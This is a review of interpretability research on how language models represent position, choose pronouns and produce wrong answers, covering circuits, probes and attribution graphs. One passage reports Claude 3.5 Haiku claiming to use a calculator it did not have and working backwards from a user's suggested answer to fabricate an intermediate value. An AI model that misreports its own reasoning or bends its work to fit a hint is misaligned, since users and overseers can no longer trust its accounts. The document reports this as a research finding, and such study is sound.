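All nine models encode word order in a similar way, but newer designs mix the mechanisms differently. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same kind of test on 22 models, using lists of twenty items. Thirteen use *rotary position embedding* (RoPE) in the same way in every layer. RoPE rotates each word's query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the word's position, so that attention can depend on the distance between words. The other nine are hybrids that vary the position encoding from layer to layer, and some omit it from certain layers.

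Among answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, the share that matched the positional mechanism ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in Gemma-4 2B. The positional mechanism had the largest share in all thirteen standard models, while either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share in each of the nine hybrids.

The models also differ in size and training data, so Enouen and Galhotra compared three small models that other researchers had trained under matching conditions. The first used RoPE in every layer. The second did the same, but half of its layers could attend only to the previous 128 tokens. The third had the same short-range layers and used RoPE only in those. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones was 0.30 in the first model, 0.40 in the second and 0.14 in the third. Removing RoPE from the long-range layers reduced reliance on position,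 but limiting the range of attention did not.

A likely reason is that the third model represents each item's position less accurately. A linear classifier could identify an item's place in the list from the model's activity 94.8% of the time for the first model, but only 82.7% for the third. It could identify the object paired with each item about 99% of the time for both.

The two models also fail on different inputs. In one test, Enouen and Galhotra hid four values in a long text, each labelled with a key of four hyphenated words, and asked for one of them. When the keys shared two words, the model with RoPE everywhere scored 84.6% and the one with RoPE only in short-range layers scored 57.4%. On a task that required returning several values for the same key, the first model scored 35.0% and the second 80.8%. This fits the difference in mechanisms, since a model that searches by content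 should find everything relevant but confuse similar keys. But the researchers did not intervene on the mechanisms during these tests, so the evidence for this link is indirect.

Whether an explanation holds therefore depends on the model as well as the inputs. A researcher who established the mix of mechanisms in Qwen2.5 and applied it to Gemma-4 would have the right three mechanisms in the wrong proportions, and would probably mispredict which prompts are difficult.

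### Competing mechanisms in pronoun choice

Mechanisms also compete when a model chooses a pronoun. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts about a technician who goes by "they" and a customer who goes by "she", then asked for the technician's pronoun. A model that tracks who uses which pronoun should answer "they". One that repeats the most recent pronoun would answer "she", and one that relies on a stereotype about technicians would answer "he".

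Trinley and colleagues used interchange interventions to look for each of the three mechanisms in six models, and could change the models' answers through all of them. They then fitted a weighted combination of the mechanisms to ten models. The combination's Jensen–Shannon similarity to the models' actual probabilities was between 0.915 and 0.995.

These scores are higher than those for lists, but they are weaker evidence for a mixture, because simpler explanations sometimes score almost as well or better. In OLMo-2 1B, the stereotype alone scored 0.991, compared with 0.995 for the full combination. In OLMo-2 13B, leaving correct tracking out of the combination raised the score from 0.953 to 0.975. The evidence for a mixture is stronger in Qwen2.5 7B, where the full combination scored 0.915 and no single mechanism scored above 0.870.

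Better evidence of competition comes from ablating attention heads. Trinley and colleagues identified one head in Qwen2.5 7B that copies recent pronouns. Ablating it raised the model's accuracy from 46% to 90% on 50 held-out prompts, while ablating a random head had little effect. The model must already have been able to find the right pronoun, with a second mechanism overriding it. This is hard to reconcile with a sharp switch between mechanisms, where only one is active at a time.

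### Measuring whether a circuit stays the same

Researchers have to guess what the mechanisms are before they can apply any of these methods. Sun's *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* instead measures how much a circuit changes between kinds of input, without interpreting the circuit. The paper motivates this with the example of a model that has to decide whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. Going through the string and switching the answer at every 1 works at any length. If the model instead learns a different algorithm for each length, it must fail beyond some length, because it has a finite number of parameters and there are infinitely many lengths.

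The argument is informal and gives no estimate of where failure would begin. It also assumes that each new algorithm needs more room, which may not be true if the algorithms share most of their parts. The reverse conclusion doesn't follow either, since a model could apply the same faulty algorithm at every length.

To measure consistency, Sun replaces the usual circuit, in which each edge is either in or out, with a *soft circuit* that gives every edge a number. For edge $e$ and a class of inputs $s$, this number is the average increase in the model's loss $L$ when the edge is ablated:

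$$c_s(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim s}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big],$$

where $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model without the edge. In practice, Sun estimates these numbers with EAP-IG, the gradient method of Hanna and colleagues.

Two soft circuits are similar if they rank the edges in a similar order. Sun measures this with Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. *Circuit stability* is the average correlation between two classes of input drawn at random. If there are several ways of dividing the task into classes, the lowest average counts:

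$$\min_{\mathcal{S}}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,s'\sim\mathcal{S}}\big[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\big].$$

Common classes of input affect the average more than rare ones do, so a model can count as stable even if it handles a few unusual cases differently.

### Addition with numbers of different lengths

Sun applied this measure to addition in Gemma-2 2B. Both numbers had between one and eight digits, which gives 64 combinations of lengths, each with its own soft circuit. When a correlation of at least 0.6 counted as a match, the combinations formed about five families: numbers of equal length, numbers whose lengths differed by one digit, a longer first number, a longer second number, and a single-digit second number.

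The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one, and as the threshold approaches 1, every combination becomes its own family. Most of the families appear between 0.58 and 0.79. The model therefore relies on a common set of important parts for all 64 combinations, rather than five separate addition circuits, but the relative importance of those parts changes with the lengths of the numbers. This looks more like gradual variation than a sharp switch, although the measure can't show whether several mechanisms are at work on the same sum. Other researchers have explained arithmetic in language models as a combination of many narrow rules of thumb, which is compatible with this result.

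The differences between families correspond to differences in accuracy. Changing the order of two numbers doesn't change their sum, so a model that had learned addition should be equally accurate in either order. Gemma-2 2B was right on 70% of sums with a six-digit number followed by a two-digit one, but on 47% with the order reversed. It got 48% of sums right when both numbers had seven digits, and 22% when the first had six. Accuracy was lower on the shorter sums, so overall length can't explain the result.

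Accuracy could still be poor within a family. For sums of equal-length numbers, which all belonged to the same family, it fell from 95% with one digit to 22% with eight. Sun fitted a smooth curve to this decline and took the close fit as a sign that small errors accumulate as the model reuses its parts. But the curve has three adjustable parameters and only eight points to match, so the close fit is weak evidence for this explanation. Using similar parts at every length was not enough for reliable addition.

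In another experiment, Sun tested whether a change of circuit is always a bad sign. The small model phi-1.5 evaluated logical expressions with and without brackets. If "not" is the only operator, brackets don't change the answer, but the model used different circuits for the two versions, and adding brackets lowered its accuracy by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and" or "or", brackets can change the answer. The model again used different circuits, but its accuracy was much less affected. A change of circuit is therefore a warning sign mainly when the task gives no reason for it.

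Sun also found that asking Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B to reason step by step about sports statements made their circuits more stable. But this experiment divided the statements into five random groups, so, as Sun acknowledges, it measured how much the soft circuits vary from sample to sample. It does not show whether the models changed mechanism between different kinds of statement.

In the addition results, circuits correlate with accuracy, but the causation could run in either direction. A change of circuit might cause errors, or a failing model might produce different importance scores because its outputs are less certain. Intervening on the parts that differ between two families would help distinguish these explanations.

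The scoring method also affects the result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared EAP-IG with RelP, another method of scoring components, and found an average correlation of 0.36 between their scores on the same example. This is lower than the threshold at which Sun's 64 kinds of sum merged into one family. Because Sun used EAP-IG for all of them, the kinds of sum can still be meaningfully compared with each other, but the absolute values are weak evidence of how similar the underlying computations are.

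Whether a model's mechanism appears to change also depends on whether researchers compare whole components or individual neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that models largely reuse the same attention heads and MLP layers across inputs for one task, but mostly not the same neurons.

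## What happens inside a model when it gives a wrong answer?

Sun's addition experiments link changes in a circuit to lower accuracy, but they do not show what goes wrong in any particular sum. Other researchers start from the errors and trace them through neurons, attention heads and layers. In most of their cases, components that help produce right answers are also involved in the wrong ones. A good explanation of how a model succeeds therefore also explains part of how it fails, though that part ranges from nearly all of the failure to almost none.

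### Sums from many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, every number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer at once. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. MLP layers in the second half of the network then build up the answer there.

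Each MLP layer consists of thousands of *neurons*. A neuron computes one number from the current input, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by that number. The support that the neurons give to a candidate result $r$ on prompt $x$ is roughly

$$\text{support}(r, x) = \sum_n a_n(x)\, v_n[r],$$

where $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $v_n[r]$ is how much its vector raises the logit of $r$. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for high faithfulness.

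Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One in layer 24 activates on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one operand, such as the first number being even, and often pass information to later layers instead of raising the logits of particular results.

A simplified example shows how such rules can settle on 158. Take the neuron for 150 to 180 and add two invented ones, one that supports numbers ending in 8 and one that supports numbers from 130 to 160. Let each add one point:

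| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | 130 to 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each of the three neurons supports more than one number, and 158 is the only number they all support. If the neuron for the last digit added 0.1 instead of 1, 158 would lead 157 by only 0.1, and a small contribution from elsewhere in the model could produce a wrong answer.

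To test whether the model depends on these rules, Nikankin and colleagues sorted the important neurons into types and switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on sums that fit the switched-off type's rule, and by less on other sums. Each answer draws on several rules, so the model can often still answer correctly without one type.

They then compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B completed correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons matched the prompts it got wrong, which suggests that the errors did not come from a shortage of rules. However, the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on those prompts. A neuron may respond to most sums with an even first number but stay inactive on a particular one, or its vector may add only a little support for the right answer.

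The mechanism that produces right answers therefore explains part of the failure, but only if the explanation includes how strongly each neuron contributes. A list of matching rules alone would suggest the opposite. The evidence is thin because the difference in support is small. The comparison also covers only the right answer, whereas an error requires some wrong number to receive more support than the right one. The analysis may have missed neurons that mainly support wrong numbers, because the search for important neurons used only sums that the model got right.

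### Outvoted components

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on closing the parentheses in a line of Python code. After "print(str(str(472", for example, the model should produce three. The models' vocabularies contain separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the model has only four possible answers, which makes it easier to see what favours the wrong ones.

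Rai and colleagues tested CodeLlama 7B, Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and four versions of GPT-2. All seven models were perfect when the line needed one or two parentheses, but most did poorly when it needed three or four. Every GPT-2 model scored 0% on lines that needed four.

For each attention head and neuron, the researchers checked which of the four tokens its output raised most. They call a mechanism *sound* if it favours the right token with at least 70% accuracy on at least two of the four versions of the task, which differ in how many parentheses the line needs. *Faulty* mechanisms are less reliable and raise wrong tokens on many inputs. The second version matters because a head that always favours a single parenthesis would be right whenever the line needs one and wrong the rest of the time.

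Sound components are rare. Of the 1,024 attention heads in CodeLlama, 27 reached 70% accuracy for one number of parentheses, six did so for two numbers, and one did so for all four. That head, head 0 in layer 30, was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96% accuracy.

Most components also raise the scores of wrong tokens along with the right one. One CodeLlama neuron raises the scores of both the three- and the four-parenthesis tokens when the line needs four. Some components reliably raise the right token's score when that token is needed, but no component raises a token's score mainly when that token is right. The model's answer depends on the total of many such contributions.

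Faulty components can together outweigh sound ones. Suppose the line needs three parentheses, and a sound head adds 2 to the logit of the correct token. If ten faulty components each add 0.3 to the logit of the token for two parentheses, they add 3 in total, and the model gives the wrong answer. Doubling the sound head's output would add 4 to the correct token's logit, and the model would answer correctly.

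Rai and colleagues used this idea to build a repair method called RASTEER. It ranks heads by how many versions of the task they handle and how well they promote the right tokens, then multiplies the outputs of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% with both three and four parentheses. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on every version, except GPT-2 small with four parentheses. The researchers could not explain that exception.

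Amplifying the heads did little harm to performance on other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, amplifying 20 heads changed CodeLlama's score from 30.48% to 29.87%, Pythia's from 10.36% to 10.97%, and Llama 2's from 11.58% to 17.07%. The same method, with heads chosen for arithmetic, raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14.41% to 34.66%. Llama3-8B, which was already much better at arithmetic, improved by 0.1 to 6 points, depending on the operation.

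The repair shows that several models already contained heads favouring the right answer when they got it wrong. It is weaker evidence that the faulty components caused the errors, because amplifying a head that favours the right answer would also help if that head were just too weak. Suppressing the faulty components would test this more directly. The researchers also warn that their uniform, artificial prompts may exaggerate the benefit.

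Identifying a circuit of causally important heads would not have been enough to find this repair in every model. When Rai and colleagues amplified heads ranked by activation patching, the larger models improved about as much as with RASTEER, but the smaller GPT-2 models did not. In GPT-2 medium, accuracy fell from about 100% to 4% when they amplified five circuit heads that act on earlier words along with ten heads that worked well by themselves. A head can be essential to a task without directly promoting the right answer, and amplifying it can disrupt the heads that depend on it.

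### A right answer that a probe can find

Researchers can sometimes read the right answer from a model's internal activity even though the model gives a different one. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, call this a procedural hallucination when the answer follows directly from the prompt. In one test, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and later sets KEY2 to "banana", with a long stretch of filler after each. The model then has to give the value of KEY1. In a harder version, the prompt assigns several values to the same key, and the model has to give the first.

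The researchers separate two kinds of error. The model may fail to produce any of the roughly 50 candidate words, or it may produce the wrong one. For the second kind, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to read a piece of information from the model's internal activity. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, using the residual stream at the last layer:

| Task | Filler length in tokens | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy when the model chose a wrong word |
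|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| One key, first value | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| One key, first value | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% |

Guessing would be right about 2% of the time, so the probe finds information about the right word in every case. But 73.9% is the best of the four results, and the information is much harder to recover when the filler is longer. It also appears late in the network, since a probe in the middle was right only 8.3% of the time on the easiest test.

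Activation patching gives some idea of where the error arises. In three families of models, copying the outputs of late attention layers from a successful run tended to restore the right word, while late MLP layers tended to corrupt it. This locates the conflict but does not show how the model finds the right word when it succeeds, so the error cannot be derived from an explanation of how it succeeds.

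Karim and colleagues repaired many of the errors by restating the right pairing every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 on the two-key task. Because the repair puts fresh copies of the pairing close to the question, this result shows that the model can do the task over a short distance, but not that the original information was still usable.

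### What a probe can and cannot show

Karim and colleagues describe unused information mathematically. Let $V$ be the right value, $H$ the model's internal state and $Y$ its answer. The mutual information $I(V;Y)$ measures how much knowing the answer reduces uncertainty about the right value. Since the model computes $Y$ from $H$, the answer cannot contain more information about $V$ than the internal state does:

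$$I(V;Y) \le I(V;H).$$

If $f(H)$ is the output of a probe, then $I(V;f(H)) \le I(V;H)$ as well. So if the probe's output is more informative about $V$ than the model's answer is, the model must be leaving information unused. This is a weak conclusion, because the prompt contains the right word and a sufficiently powerful classifier could always recover it from there. It is more interesting that a simple classifier can recover the word at a particular place in the network. Only an intervention can show whether later layers can use it there.

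Training the probe can also make a model appear to know more than it does. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) gave factual questions to eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When a model chose the wrong first token, they tested whether the right one was readable in the middle layers and scored higher than other answers of the same type. A trained probe passed this test on 27.2% to 30.8% of the failures, depending on the model. The same kind of probe, trained on random labels, passed on 10.0% to 14.9%, so between a third and a half of the apparent rate arises even without correct training labels. Three methods of reading the answer agreed on only 9.8% to 16.0% of the failures.

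Ruscio and Thompson then changed the final internal state $h$. If $u$ is the direction that raises the right token's logit, scaled to length 1, the edited state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (T - h \cdot u)\,u,$$

where $T$ is the median support for the right token when the model succeeds. This made the right first token win in 83.0% to 92.2% of the failures. Setting the strongest wrong token to its usual level in successful cases did so in only 2.6% to 7.6%. Typical support for the right token was therefore enough to win most of the time, while typical support for its rival was not.

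The edit does not prove that the model knew the answer, because the researchers have to supply the answer to perform it. It even worked somewhat less well on failures where the right token was readable than on other failures with a similar margin. A right first token also didn't usually lead to a right answer, and the full answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0% of the edited cases.

Their better evidence comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format but not in another. They took the residual stream from the successful run, three quarters of the way through the network, and copied it into the failing run. This recovered the right first token in 55.6% to 88.9% of cases, while copying from a successful run on a different question did so in at most 12.0%. There were only 18 to 45 such pairs per model, but in each pair the model had clearly been able to retrieve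 the fact in one format, so it was not just guessing.

### Counting repeated words

A probe can also detect something that is only correlated with the answer. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked models to count how often "apple" appears in a list. Llama-3.2-1B answers "8" when the word appears ten times, although a probe predicts the count almost perfectly from the first layer onwards. Venkatesh concludes that the model has the right count and that a late MLP layer overwrites it.

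But the prompts for the probe differed only in how many words the list contained, so longer prompts always had higher counts. The probe could have been detecting prompt length, which would not show that the model had counted anything.

Removing the suspected layer gives little support to the proposed explanation of the 1B model's errors. The layer changes the leading candidate from "12" to "8" for all lists of eight to fifteen words. Without its output, the model still answered "8" for nine, ten and eleven words, and "16" for twelve and fifteen. The layer affects the answer, but removing it never corrected a wrong count.

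The evidence for a competing mechanism is better in Llama-3.2-3B, which answers "14" for ten repeated words. When Venkatesh replaced the output of one late MLP layer with its average over lists of different words, the answers moved close to the true counts: "9" for nine words, "11" for ten and "13" for twelve. Separating the words with commas, new lines or vertical bars also made the model answer correctly for ten words, but none of these separators helped the 1B model. The same kind of mistake can evidently have different causes, even in two models from the same family.

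### When the output already contains the signal

Some useful signals can be read without access to the model's internal state. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "YES" on every trial and so scored exactly 50%. Its preference for "YES" still varied with the right answer, but never fell low enough for the model to answer "NO". A different cut-off between the two could therefore recover information missing from the final answer. In such a case, the failure is in the last comparison, and there may be no need to look for a broken circuit.

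Probes and answers also need to be compared on the same measure. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUC of 98.2%, while the model's written answers detected 45.1% of the hazards. An AUC measures how well a score ranks the cases, while a detection rate depends on where the cut-off lies. The 53-point difference therefore does not measure how much knowledge went unused, though the study treats it as a gap between knowledge and action. The probe did find a strong signal, but the mechanistic methods in the study could not correct the model's errors.

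### Checking numbers instead of the calculation

A model may also misjudge an answer because it checks something other than whether the answer is right. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short word problems with worked solutions and asked whether each solution was valid. A solution might contain the line "5 + 8 = 16" and then conclude that Jane has 13 apples. The models' average accuracy in catching such errors was between 60% and 99%.

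They did so largely by comparing the result of the calculation with the number in the final sentence, rather than by checking the sum. The circuits that Bertolazzi and colleagues found contain *consistency heads*, which make this comparison. If the two numbers match, these heads attend strongly from each digit of one to the corresponding digit of the other. If the numbers are 16 and 13, the heads do this only for the shared first digit.

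This explanation predicts that the model should accept a solution stating that 5 + 8 = 16 and that Jane has 16 apples, because the numbers agree. As predicted, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on pairs of right and wrong solutions fell to 12.4%, mostly because it called the wrong ones valid. The other three models also performed very poorly. Copying the activity of six consistency heads from a solution with mismatched numbers alone changed many of the model's verdicts.

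All four models gave the right result every time when asked to complete the equation. But the check takes place in the middle layers, before the correct result becomes readable in later ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers took the residual stream from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated result and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. This made the correct result available to the layers that perform the check, and accuracy on solutions that repeated the same error rose by about 81 points.

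The mechanism behind the models' correct answers explains their errors better here than in the other cases. Bertolazzi and colleagues searched for circuits using only prompts that the models judged correctly, yet the circuits they found also predicted when the models would be wrong. The result is limited to problems that involve adding two single digits and to models with at most 3.8 billion parameters.

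### Familiar names and invented calculations

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. They used *attribution graphs*, which approximate the model's MLP layers with more interpretable features and trace how these features influence one another on a single prompt. They then tested the graphs by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

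Haiku appears to decline to answer by default. Questions to the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it cannot find a record of such a person. When asked about Michael Jordan, features linked to known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

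A model can make up an answer when it recognises a name but lacks the information requested. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. Several of the features for known people and known answers were weakly active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When they activated the same features for a less famous researcher, whose papers the model had declined to name, it invented one.

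The circuit that lets the model answer questions about Jordan also explains why it tried to answer the one about Karpathy. It does not explain why the model named that particular paper, except that the paper was a plausible guess. The account is also incomplete, since the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and activating the features for unknown names did not stop the model from answering the question about Jordan.

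In the other case, the model describes a calculation that it apparently does not do. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, Haiku wrote that it was using a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, and the number it gave seems to have been a guess. By contrast, when a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Haiku working out the square root of 64.

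When the user suggested that the final answer was 4, Haiku worked backwards from it. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Suppressing the features for the suggested answer or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku's value for the cosine away from 0.8. Suggesting other final answers changed that value to match. A similar hint did not change Haiku's final answer to the square-root problem, which it could solve.

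Knowing how the model finds a square root would not help explain either of these cosines, because a different process had replaced the calculation. The evidence for backward reasoning is fairly strong, because changing the hint changed the result in the expected way. The evidence for guessing is weaker, since the graph may have missed a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method also does not show why the model attended to the hint.

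### Evidence from larger models

Most of the models in these studies have fewer than 10 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. For larger models, much of the evidence comes from their answers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested leading model families without external tools. The models still made many errors when they correctly answered separate questions about the facts they needed. Missing facts therefore cannot explain all the errors, but such tests do not show which internal process failed.

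*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines models that reason in writing before they answer. Under sustained pressure to choose a wrong option, they sometimes write sound reasoning and then give a wrong answer. In 84% of these cases, the right letter was the most probable one immediately after the reasoning. This places the failure between the reasoning and the answer, but the test measures only output probabilities, so it does not identify the components responsible.

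Anthropic has also experimented with attribution graphs on a larger model, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter*, a video by Claudius Papirus, describes a maths problem for which training had supplied a wrong answer. The model repeatedly worked out 24 and then wrote 48. This looks like a trained response competing with a calculation. According to the video, features related to panic and frustration were active at the time, but their activity does not show what produced the 48.

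### Four kinds of failure

These cases suggest four ways in which a model can arrive at a wrong answer:

| Kind of failure | Case | Main evidence | Does the mechanism behind success account for the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal too weak | Sums in Nikankin and colleagues | Less total support for the right result | Partly, if the explanation includes strengths |
| Signal too weak | Factual questions in Ruscio and Thompson | Copying activity from a successful prompt often restores the first token | Unclear, since the source of the support is unknown |
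| Competing mechanism | Parentheses in Rai and colleagues | Amplifying sound heads corrects the answer | Partly, if it includes the faulty components |
| Competing mechanism | Repeated words in Llama-3.2-3B, from Venkatesh | Replacing one layer's output moves the answer towards the true count | No, the layer favours a fixed number |
| Competing mechanism | Cosine with a hint in Lindsey and colleagues | Changing the hint changes the result | No, the model works backwards |
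| Information not passed on | Two keys in Karim and colleagues | A probe finds the right word, and patching late layers changes the answer | Unclear, since the mechanism of success is unknown |
| Check of the wrong thing | Worked solutions in Bertolazzi and colleagues | Matching numbers make the models accept wrong sums | Yes, almost entirely |
| Check of the wrong thing | Familiar names in Lindsey and colleagues | Suppressing features for known names leads to a refusal | Largely, but not the choice of answer |

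The cosine example without a hint is hard to classify. If the model was guessing, there was no signal for the right answer inside it.

The distinction between a weak signal and a competing mechanism is not sharp either, because raising the right candidate's logit or lowering that of its strongest rival can correct the same mistake. To decide which logit is abnormal, researchers need a baseline, such as the levels Ruscio and Thompson measured in successful cases. On their factual questions, weak support for the right token mattered more. But in the IOI errors Zhang and colleagues traced, information about the object steered the name movers towards the wrong name, which is closer to a competing mechanism.

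The diagnosis that information was not passed on needs the most care, because neither a probe nor a feature that is more active on failures can establish it alone. In GPT-2 small, the feature for "keys" was more active on failures, but removing it did not help. The diagnosis requires an intervention showing that the information changes the answer once it reaches the right place.

A single error can also belong to more than one kind. The models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied accept a wrong sum because they compare the stated numbers, which is the wrong thing to check. They do this partly because the correct result becomes available too late for a better check.

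## When do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Researchers who suspect that a model handles two kinds of input differently can extract a circuit for each and compare them. In 2026 this approach gave conflicting results. Two studies found that circuits for the same task varied between prompts, and presented this as evidence of different mechanisms. Another found circuits that looked different but worked almost equally well on each other's inputs. The results conflict partly because only some changes of wording alter what a model has to compute, and partly because the programs that search for circuits can return different ones even for prompts of the same kind.

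### Tracing one prompt at a time

Most search programs average over many prompts, so they cannot show whether a model processes two prompts differently. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) introduced ACC++ in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. This method traces a separate circuit for each prompt from one ordinary run of the model, without patching.

ACC++ looks for the causes of each attention head's choice of where to attend. A head's score for attending from word $d$ to word $s$ depends on the residual streams at the two positions, $x_d$ and $x_s$, and on a matrix $\Omega$ that training has fixed. A standard decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions:

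$$x_d^\top\, \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s).$$

Each pair acts as a channel, and the score rises when $x_d$ contains $u_k$ and $x_s$ contains $v_k$. Because the residual stream is a sum, ACC++ can calculate how much each earlier component contributed to each channel. Each of these contributions is a possible *signal*. ACC++ ranks the signals by their estimated effect and subtracts them one at a time until the head would no longer attend to the word. The subtracted signals become edges of the circuit, and ACC++ then traces the heads that produced them.

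Franco and colleagues traced circuits on IOI prompts that the models answered correctly, using both name orders and 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for each name order, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller clusters that corresponded to the wording.

In GPT-2 small, the signals suggest that one of the name movers, head 9 in layer 9, uses different cues depending on whether the right name comes first or second. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads appear to mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover then uses that mark to find the name. When the right name comes first, the mark doesn't help, and the name mover relies on more general cues about parallel structure. The signals it receives in the two orders point in partly opposite directions.

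A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of GPT-2's signals passed a statistical test of whether their description fitted. A simpler reading is that one mechanism controls which position the name movers select, and the signal differs because the position does. This fits with Wang and colleagues' finding that reversing the S-inhibition signals makes the model choose the other name. It does not explain why Franco and colleagues found different heads supplying the information earlier in the circuit. But they did not test whether a circuit from one order works on the other.

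### Grouping prompts before the search

Averaging can also merge two mechanisms into one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows this with a dataset that is half addition and half questions about which item is in which box. In Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit for addition alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and a circuit for the box questions alone had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. A single circuit from the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, at least as high as each separate circuit scored on its own task. Nearly all of its edges were in at least one of the separate circuits. High faithfulness is therefore not evidence that a dataset involves only one mechanism.

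The researchers then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, difficulty or kind of item, and extracted a circuit for each variant that a model could do. For 136 pairs of variants in three models, they tested whether each variant's circuit stayed faithful on the other variant's prompts.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
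|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Items in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence of different mechanisms. Transfer in one direction is ambiguous, because one variant may need everything the other needs plus something more. Circuit overlap, measured as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit, did little to distinguish these cases. Its median was 0.45 when neither circuit transferred, 0.55 when one did and 0.54 when both did.

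Even the seven failures need a further check, because the researchers allowed for chance variation in the test prompts but not for variation in the search. Two circuits from the same variant might also have failed to transfer to each other's prompts.

To fix this, they propose grouping prompts before extracting any circuits. The program scores each edge's importance on every prompt, groups prompts with similar important edges, and finds one circuit per group. On a mixture of indirect object identification (IOI) and repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, it formed seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. Random groups produced circuits that worked on both tasks.

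Within a task, the gain over random grouping was smaller. For the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, the program largely separated the two variants into different groups. The resulting circuits showed a clear boundary between the variants in four pairs and a weaker one in a fifth, while random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers had to specify the number of groups because the automatic criterion split the data too finely. They present the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, which is the strongest claim the results support.

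### Circuits that differ but do the same job

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied how common the words in their prompts were. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the sixth word whether the words are rare or common, so the change should not affect what it has to compute.

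They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the Pythia models' training data, and added a mixed condition. For each of five models, they ran ACDC, which deletes edges one at a time, on three independent sets of prompts per condition, producing 75 circuits.

At first the circuits seemed specialised. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were consistently bigger. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but those from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Circuits also overlapped more within bands than between them, as the first two columns of figures below show.

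| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
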